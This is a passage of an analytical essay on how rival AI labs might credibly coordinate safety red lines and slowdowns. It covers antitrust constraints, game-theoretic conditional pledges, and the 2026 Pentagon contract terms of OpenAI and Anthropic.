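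*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a professional body that had banned its members from competing on price for projects. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful, and said that such arguments should be made to Congress. Labs that said "if we compete for this contract, someone will build an unsafe weapon" would be making much the same argument.

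The third case, *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), did not directly involve prices. Dentists had agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers, which used them to decide what treatment to pay for. The dentists said that insurers might make bad medical decisions from X-rays alone. The Court condemned the agreement under the rule of reason because it denied customers something that dentists would otherwise have competed to provide.

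Labs do have a counter-argument. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white-owned shops to demand equal rights. In the lawyers' case, the Court distinguished that boycott because its participants were not seeking an economic advantage for themselves. Labs that refused a lucrative contract to prevent mass surveillance could argue that they were not seeking one either.

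But the labs would be competing sellers, whereas the residents were customers. An agreement would also protect each lab from losing the contract to the others, which is an economic advantage and the reason for wanting the agreement. No court has decided a case like this. A lab's lawyers would probably treat a joint refusal as too risky, particularly since the government is the customer that would be refused, enforces the Sherman Act, and can sue for three times its losses as a buyer.

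Labs have much more freedom when they ask for a law together. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) and later cases, companies can jointly petition the government even if the law they want would hurt their competitors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could sign one letter asking Congress to ban AI mass surveillance of Americans. They could not agree to withhold their models until Congress acted, because the lawyers in Washington claimed this protection for their own boycott and lost. Courts disagree about whether the protection applies when companies deal with the government as a customer.

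### When public statements become evidence

Labs might hope to avoid an agreement by making matching statements separately. Courts accept that companies can act alike without conspiring. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit that alleged little more than parallel behaviour by telephone companies. Plaintiffs need some further reason to infer an agreement.

The features that create common knowledge can supply that reason. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, asking each to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each distributor knew the others had received the same request. They then made similar changes. The Court found that this was enough for a conspiracy, even without proof that the distributors had discussed it with each other.

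A public statement can also be an offer to collude. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors how a price war with the company's only rival could end. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted.

| What a lab does | Likely position under US competition law |
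|---|---|
| Announces alone that it will refuse certain uses | Generally lawful |
| Announces the same line after a rival, for its own reasons | Lawful, but plaintiffs may cite it as evidence |
| Says that it will refuse if its rivals do | Could count as an invitation to agree |
| Agrees with a rival to refuse | High risk, even for safety reasons |
| Joins rivals in asking for a law | Usually protected |

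A lawsuit over a different kind of safety promise shows how plaintiffs can use public statements. In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for labs to slow the development of advanced AI, and Altman supported him. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the consumers accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement.

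The plaintiffs rely on statements by executives and press reports, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which they cite as a sign that the companies knew the risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

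A complaint is only an allegation, and the companies can argue that each made its own decision. But the case suggests that some ways of making a declaration credible to rivals also create legal risk. If labs publish at an agreed time, repeat each other's wording or acknowledge each other's promises, rivals can more easily believe that they will all refuse, but it is also easier to allege that they made an agreement. Employees can do all of these things at much lower legal risk. A company is safer if it explains its red line in terms of its own values, customers and technical limits, and keeps records showing that it decided alone.

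### The debate over an exemption for AI safety

Labs and their lawyers had complained about legal uncertainty for years before the lawsuit. The Justice Department and the FTC added to that uncertainty in late 2024, when they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, published in 2000, without replacing them. In 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a proposal to give AI companies limited protection. Members of both parties introduced a similar bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate on 23 July 2026.

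Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors worked on the 2025 proposal, presents the case for the bill. Its main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation by Chinese labs. The article acknowledges that rivalry between the companies may also limit cooperation. As a precedent, it cites cybersecurity, where the two agencies issued reassuring guidance in 2014 and Congress passed a legal protection in 2015.

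The bill would let companies share information about listed AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice. In court, companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for that purpose alone.

The bill would do little for the red lines of February 2026. The risks it lists include theft by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control over AI, but not mass surveillance by the US government. Labs might argue that some autonomous weapons reduce human control of AI, but the bill does not mention them.

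The bill's treatment of boycotts is also unclear. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) says boycotts "stay illegal", but the bill's text applies that limit only to sharing information, not to agreements to restrict AI. Labs that wanted to refuse the Pentagon together would have to explain their plan in advance to another federal department.

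The argument became more heated after Amodei's essay. He wanted the US government to help the labs coordinate and to grant an antitrust waiver for some of their discussions. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He is right about anything a lab can do alone. For example, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A lab can also refuse a contract on its own.

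OpenAI seems to have gone beyond independent action and coordinated with other labs. The day after Altman's remarks, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reports. This weakens the claim that antitrust law prevents labs from talking at all. It also gave the plaintiffs more to cite than matching statements.

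Critics suspect that the labs want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The suspicion is reasonable for a general slowdown, which could protect the leading labs' profits. It fits a red line on surveillance less well, because a lab that keeps to one turns down business.

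Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not trade off competition against safety at all. Miller is more optimistic, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

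The Justice Department and the FTC were revising their general guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), but had issued nothing specific to AI security by August. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a particular plan. Just Security notes that even a favourable opinion would not prevent private lawsuits or state-law claims, and that getting an answer often takes months. Anthropic, by comparison, had three days between Hegseth's ultimatum and his deadline.

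## Promises that bind only if rivals join

When a lab loses nothing by breaking a red line, the labs in the two-lab example are in a prisoner's dilemma, and being certain that the other will refuse doesn't stop either from signing. A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if named others make and keep the same promise. It can lead both labs to refuse even here, but only if somebody can enforce it.

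### Why pledging is never worse

Suppose each lab can make this pledge: "We will refuse the contract if the other lab makes this pledge too. If it doesn't, we are free to sign." Once both have pledged, a court or other enforcer makes sure they refuse the contract.

| | B pledges | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A pledges | 6, 6 | 3, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

If both labs pledge, both have to refuse and each gets 6. If either doesn't pledge, neither has to refuse, so both sign and get 3 each. A gains 3 by pledging if B pledges, and loses nothing if B doesn't. So A needs no confidence in B to pledge, whereas in the assurance version of the example it had to be 60% sure that B would refuse.

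An unconditional promise with the same enforcement would be much riskier, because A would get 0 if B signed. The condition removes that outcome.

Pledging is never worse, but it isn't always better. If each lab expects the other to withhold, neither gains by pledging, and they may both withhold. A small cost can tip the balance. Suppose a lab that pledges alone loses an amount c, perhaps because the government punishes it for trying to organise a refusal. If A thinks B will pledge with probability q, it does better to pledge when

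6q + (3 − c)(1 − q) > 3, or q > c / (3 + c).

If c is 1, A has to be more than 25% sure that B will pledge, and if c is 3, more than 50% sure. The labs could bring c close to zero by each giving a sealed pledge to a third party, who would publish the pledges only if both arrived.

### What happens without enforcement

A pledge that nobody can enforce doesn't change what either lab does. Once both labs have pledged, A still gets 8 by signing the contract and 6 by refusing, so it signs. B expects this and signs too. A clause that releases B if A breaks its pledge helps only if B can still get the contract.

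The enforcer can impose an inescapable penalty on any lab that breaks the pledge, even if its rival breaks it too. It doesn't need to make signing impossible.

| Penalty | Signing alone | Both signing | Result once both have pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Both sign |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Assurance game with a critical belief of 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | Refusing is better whatever the other does |

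Any penalty above 2 is enough to make joint refusal an equilibrium.

Finding an enforcer is difficult. A court could enforce a contract between the labs, but competition law makes an agreement to refuse a customer very risky for them. The labs could deposit money with a trustee, who would give it to charity if they broke the pledge. A lab could also promise its employees something valuable if it signs with the customer, such as the right to leave with all their shares, so that they would have a reason to sue if the lab broke that promise. Tying either arrangement to a rival's pledge would still look like an agreement between competitors. A law imposing the same limit on every lab would avoid this problem, but the government that would have to pass it may also be the customer.

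### How many labs have to join

With four labs, the drafter has to decide how many must pledge before the promise takes effect. If all four must pledge, any one can block it. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by mid-February 2026, so a promise that needed all four would probably have failed.

Lowering the number to three would mean that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had to refuse the contract while xAI signed it. If xAI could do everything the military wanted, each of the three would get 0, which is worse than the 3 it would get without a pledge. A rule that any three labs are enough also tempts each lab to stay out and take the contract for itself if it expects the other three to pledge.

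A better rule names the labs that could each satisfy the buyer alone and requires a pledge from all of them. No named lab can then profit by staying out, because the others' pledges lapse if it does. The drafter can leave weaker suppliers off the list without undermining the refusal, but should set a deadline so labs don't wait for one another indefinitely while the buyer improves its offers.

### Assurance contracts and programs that read each other

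In economics, an **assurance contract** is a promise to contribute that lapses if too few people join. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they refund everyone if a project misses its target. In *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman model a group of people who offer money towards something with a fixed cost, such as a streetlight, and get their money back if the total falls short. Bagnoli and Lipman show that the group buys the light whenever it is worth more to them than it costs.

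The result requires people to know how much the others value the light. It also excludes equilibria that would collapse if people occasionally made mistakes. In the two-lab example, this rules out the equilibrium where both labs withhold their pledges, because if there is any chance that B will pledge by accident, A does better to pledge. Real executives may not reason this way, especially if pledging has a small downside.

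Alexander Tabarrok's **dominant assurance contract** (1998) deals with this weakness by paying people who pledge if too few others do. Suppose a foundation promises to pay 1 to any lab that pledges alone. Pledging now gets A 4 instead of 3 if B withholds, and still gets it 6 instead of 3 if B pledges. Pledging is better either way, so both labs pledge and the foundation pays nothing.

The payment only has to exceed what the lab loses by having pledged. It doesn't have to replace the contract, because a lab whose pledge has lapsed can still sign. But if the government might designate the lab a supply-chain risk for pledging, the loss could be far larger than a foundation could cover. The foundation could also misjudge which labs are willing to pledge. If one of four was never going to, the other three could pledge and collect the money, including any with no interest in the red line.

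Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) removes the need for an outside enforcer by letting computer programs make the decisions. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before acting. One such program follows this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, refuse. Otherwise, sign." If both labs submit it, each gets 6. If A submits anything else, B's program signs, and A gets 3 at best. A cannot cheat later either, because its program has already acted.

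The rule is fragile because one extra space in the code would make both programs sign. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will too, even if their code differs. Differences in wording create the same difficulty for labs. If A's pledge covers "mass surveillance" and B's covers "bulk surveillance of citizens", each could argue that the other had not made the same promise.

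Conditional promises can also be circular. If A and B both say "I will refuse if you refuse", they keep their word by both refusing or by both signing. If A promises to do what B does and B promises to do the opposite of what A does, they can't both keep their word. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010) by fixing in advance what every combination of promises requires. The two-lab pledge avoids it too, because it depends on whether the rival has pledged, which everyone can check before either lab acts.

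Kalai and colleagues prove that in a two-player game, conditional commitments can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the example, a lab can guarantee itself 3 by signing. Joint refusal meets this condition, but so does a lopsided deal in which a coin toss decides whether both labs refuse or A alone signs, which gives A an average of 7 and B an average of 3. So joint refusal is achievable, but the labs still have to agree on it, and a lab with a stronger position might hold out for better terms.

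| Mechanism | What it adds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance contract | Pledges lapse if too few join | Enforcement once enough have joined, and knowledge of what the others want |
| Dominant assurance contract | Payment to those who pledge if too few join | The same enforcement, and a sponsor who can pay and judges the labs correctly |
| Program equilibrium | Each player's rule depends on the other's rule | Rules that everyone can read and nobody can override |
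| Commitment folk theorem | A fixed list of conditional promises | Binding promises and agreement on which outcome to aim for |

### Safety policies that loosen when a rival is careless

Labs already make some of their safety rules depend on rivals, but they often reserve the right to relax a safeguard if rivals don't adopt it, rather than promising to match the safeguards rivals add.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

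OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI reasons that its safeguards prevent less harm if a rival's model already gives people the help those safeguards block, such as help making a weapon. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI has since said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

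Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline. The policy covers catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models and is separate from the company's red lines for military contracts. According to a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment.

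Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME also reported that Anthropic now promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

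Critics replied that if the promise to pause had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have written that from the start. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who thought Anthropic had broken its word, some of whom concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. This matters because a lab's record affects whether rivals believe its next promise. But two days after dropping the pause, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite two serious threats. A rival that took the dropped pause as evidence that Anthropic would abandon any promise would have wrongly expected it to accept those terms.

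### When these clauses steady restraint

A clause that lets a lab follow its rival can make the rival more careful. Suppose the two labs face a similar contract every year, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, and value each year's payoff at a fraction d of the previous year's. If A always refuses, B gets 8 every year by signing, so it signs. If A will sign from the following year once B has signed, B gets 8 in the first year and 3 in every later year. It gets 6 every year if both keep refusing. B does better to refuse when

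6 / (1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d / (1 − d), or d ≥ 0.4.

The threat works if B values next year at least 40% as much as this year. If A needs two years to respond, B has to value each year at least 63% as much as the year before. A lab that has just lost a long contract may need even longer to respond.

Also, OpenAI's threat to relax its safeguards can deter only a rival that wants other developers to have strong ones. A rival that doesn't care about safeguards loses nothing if OpenAI relaxes its own. The threat is weaker still because OpenAI says only that it "may" do so, which leaves rivals unsure whether it would respond at all.

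The same kind of clause can lead labs to keep weakening their safeguards if they misjudge each other. Suppose two labs, A and B, both score 10 for safeguards, and each may drop to one point above its rival. If each underestimates the other by two points, A sees B at 8 and drops to 9. B then sees A at 7 and drops to 8, A drops to 7, and so on, although neither wanted to weaken anything. If they underestimate each other by only half a point, neither moves. The clause is stable only if the margin is at least as large as the error, so OpenAI's promise to confirm a rival's lapse before responding is an important protection.

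One careless lab can also lead the others to weaken their protections. If a third lab lowers its protections to 2, a lab that promises to stay one point above its weakest rival can drop to 3. The developer with the weakest protections would then set the standard, which is close to the outcome Anthropic said it wanted to avoid. A drafter can limit this by naming the rivals that count and setting a minimum below which the lab will not go. For a red line on surveillance, the safest choice may be to leave out any clause that depends on rivals, since the people under surveillance are harmed nearly as much when another lab is also willing to help.

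### From the researchers' pledge to "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2026, people at the leading labs began to argue for slowing AI development itself. Most said that no lab could slow down alone, so their declarations show how conditional promises work in practice.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted in May, came closest to a true conditional commitment. Researchers would pledge to stop work on making models more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading lab made the same pledge. The proposal left both numbers open. The suggested labs were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety research.

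An organiser would verify each person's employer but keep the names secret until every lab reached the threshold. This would reduce the risk of pledging early, as sealed pledges would for companies. Running totals for each lab would appear under labels such as "Org. A", so researchers could see how close they were to the threshold, but nobody could tell which lab was delaying the others.

The proposal has no way to enforce pledges. A researcher could pledge, wait for the stoppage to begin and stay at work. The proposal probably also needs to let people withdraw if their circumstances change. People who stop work might lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. Staff at Chinese labs could face worse. Requiring enough pledges at all seven labs protects those who pledge from stopping alone, but it also means that too few pledges at one lab could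 block the stoppage. The author was asking for feedback and did not plan to lead the effort.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It also disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic was asking for a mechanism that would cover everyone, not promising to pause.

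In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The signers promised nothing about their own work. Their statement described a prisoner's dilemma in which each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and it asked the government to help change that. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

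Common knowledge that many people want a mechanism is useful because a lab that proposes one can expect people to listen, but it doesn't stop any lab from racing ahead in the meantime. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a more concrete proposal the same month. Under his plan, Semafor reports, labs would share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch and could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

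### Nine hours on 12 September

On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that he expected the leading labs to agree on a plan to address safety risks. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he had also told staff OpenAI might coordinate a pause with other labs, but that it was unclear whether they would all agree. Within nine hours the next day, the leaders of four labs endorsed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

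| Leader | Eastern time | Position on slowing development | Promised outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 10 a.m. | Published a three-step plan | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Altman, OpenAI | 12:30 p.m. | Agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" | The same access for evaluators |
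| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 7 p.m. | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | Nothing specific |

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps and committed Anthropic to the first whatever its rivals did. That step was to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, needed the whole industry and some help from government. The third needed agreements with other countries, including authoritarian ones.

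The evaluators also matter for the later steps. A lab can safely promise to slow down if its rivals do only if somebody can tell whether those rivals have slowed down, and Amodei called this step the key to verifying any commitment on pace.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge illustrates a general weakness of conditional promises. A lab that doesn't intend to slow down can safely promise to do so if everyone else does, as long as it expects someone to refuse. Others can learn about the lab's intentions from such a promise only if the condition might be met, or if the lab also makes a sacrifice on its own.

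None of the four leaders named a trigger, a deadline or a penalty. A real conditional commitment might have read: "From 1 January, we will wait 60 days before using a new model to improve its successors, if Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI have all published this rule by then." Rivals could have checked whether the condition was met. Each company's lawyers would have had good reason to object, given the antitrust risk.

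The joint text that followed was weaker on this point. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, none of which limits the speed of development: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee.

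The accord created no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord extended the promise of outside evaluators from two labs to six companies, but it did not make any company's duty depend on the others. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* quotes the text as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

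### What the labs had done by December

Anthropic acted on its promise about a month later. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This suggests that the evaluators could report findings uncomfortable for a company warning about AI improving itself.

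OpenAI took about two months and gave less. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of what Altman had promised in September. The terms support him. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm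 something. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and presented them as meeting the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

Even so, one lab's unconditional promise led its closest rival to match it the same day, and led both to give outsiders real access within about two months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offers one explanation. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually become more interested in it. In the terms of the two-lab example, a lab that goes first can change its rival's payoffs. This is easier for a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as admitting evaluators, than for giving up a major contract.

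The same essay, published on 30 November, announced two steps to slow development. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them without breaking a promise.

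Amodei wanted the law to require every lab to wait much longer than the 14 days Anthropic adopted alone, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on labs to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a point of no return, a 14-day wait for each would delay that point by only 84 days. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Others have debated the same question under the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness").

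The size of a lab's lead helps to explain why Anthropic adopted the shorter wait alone. Amodei wrote that leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Suppose a lab is three months ahead and loses a full day of progress for every day it waits. A 14-day wait would use up about 15% of its lead, the six-week delay nearly half, and a 90-day wait almost all of it. These are upper limits, since other work continues during a wait. A lab that cares about staying ahead can accept a 14-day wait alone but would want its rivals to join before it accepted 90 days. Häggström objects that staying ahead should not matter so much.

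## Wording the line and detecting a breach

A lab can't match a rival's red line without knowing what the line forbids, or respond to a breach without detecting it. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon made both difficult. Altman announced the deal on 27 February 2026, the day after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. He wrote that two of OpenAI's most important principles were "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force", and that the agreement included both. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that it did.

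These sounded like the limits over which the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic. Whether OpenAI had defected depended on whether it had won the same limits or accepted weaker ones under the same name, and rivals could tell only by reading the clauses.

### The two labs' terms

Neither lab has published a complete contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes Anthropic's position. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used a special version of Claude under a policy that, in Anthropic's account, would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. When the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, Anthropic agreed to all but those two. OpenAI published its main clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) on 28 February and added two more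 on 2 March.

| Subject | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, 28 February | OpenAI, 2 March additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | None |
| Surveillance at home | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
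| Purchased data | Refused bulk analysis during the talks | No mention | No deliberate tracking of Americans with such data |
| Technical limits | Looser usage rules than for civilians, and different safeguards | Cloud only, with OpenAI's own filters and cleared staff | None |

OpenAI's stated red line on weapons is broader than its contract. The red line prohibits any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract prohibits this only where another rule already requires human control. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post whose anonymous writers consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate" and that the Pentagon can rewrite it.

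OpenAI says later changes to laws and policies would make no difference, because the contract refers to them as they exist today. But in the published text, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence about human control and the general permission both refer to law and policy without a date.

The surveillance clauses have the same weakness. EFF, a digital rights group, asks what "unconstrained" means and who decides, and calls such terms "weasel words". Techdirt says any surveillance with rules is constrained, so the clause arguably permits everything the National Security Agency already does. TechRadar reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered".

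The March additions addressed some of them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the earlier text named only "private information", while the new text covers "commercially acquired" data. OpenAI also said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but the two clauses OpenAI published don't contain that assurance.

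Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, finds two gaps in the new wording. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could turn the ban into a promise to follow the law as the Pentagon reads it. The word "intentionally" could let the Pentagon say that information about Americans was only a by-product of another task.

### Technical controls or a restatement of the law

OpenAI argued that its arrangement protected the red lines better than Anthropic's contract had. It said other labs had removed safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI would provide its models only through the cloud, keep full control of its "safety stack" (the filters and other software that block or flag forbidden requests), and have engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. It could therefore check for itself whether anyone had crossed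 a line.

Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had never asked the company to change how its models behave. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes her as saying that officials told OpenAI to "refuse whatever requests you want" but not to govern military operations through usage policies. She thought technical controls were often more reliable than contract clauses.

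A filter can stop a forbidden request immediately, whereas a lab that relies on a clause must first learn of the breach and then complain, sue or leave. Tillipman agrees that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. She notes that contractors usually get money long after the event, and that ending a contract doesn't undo what the customer has already done. Many AI deals also appear to be "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract outside the main federal purchasing rules, so labs have only the remedies they negotiated.

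The published clauses don't settle whether OpenAI's filters or the permission for all lawful purposes would prevail if the filters blocked something lawful. Altman told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the protection depends partly on the Pentagon's patience and on how easily it could switch to a less restrictive lab.

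If Mulligan is right, OpenAI's real red line is in its software, where rivals can't read it. OpenAI engineers with security clearances might notice a breach, but secrecy rules could stop them from telling anyone outside. The arrangement may restrain the Pentagon but do little to reassure Anthropic or Google.

### Two uses that separate the slogans

Suppose an analyst asks a model to search purchased phone location records for a whole American city and list everyone who attended a protest. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy such data and analyse it with AI, a point Amodei had also made. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency has bought American phone location data without a warrant. In 2018, the Supreme Court required a warrant to get such records from a phone company, but an internal agency memo concluded that the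 ruling didn't cover purchases, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*.

In its negotiations, Anthropic balked at letting the department collect and analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, the Spokesman-Review reports, citing the New York Times. OpenAI's February text was much less clear on this point, because the department could have argued that records anyone could buy were not "private" and that a search under its own rules was not "unconstrained". An OpenAI spokesperson, however, read the same text as forbidding any analysis of Americans' data in a "bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", techyes reports.

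The March wording fairly clearly forbids the protest search, because that would be deliberate monitoring with purchased data. If the analyst instead searched the same records for foreign agents who visit a naval base, the model would still process the movements of every resident, but the department could say that it was not intentionally watching Americans. Anthropic's refusal seems to cover this second search, but OpenAI's contract may not.

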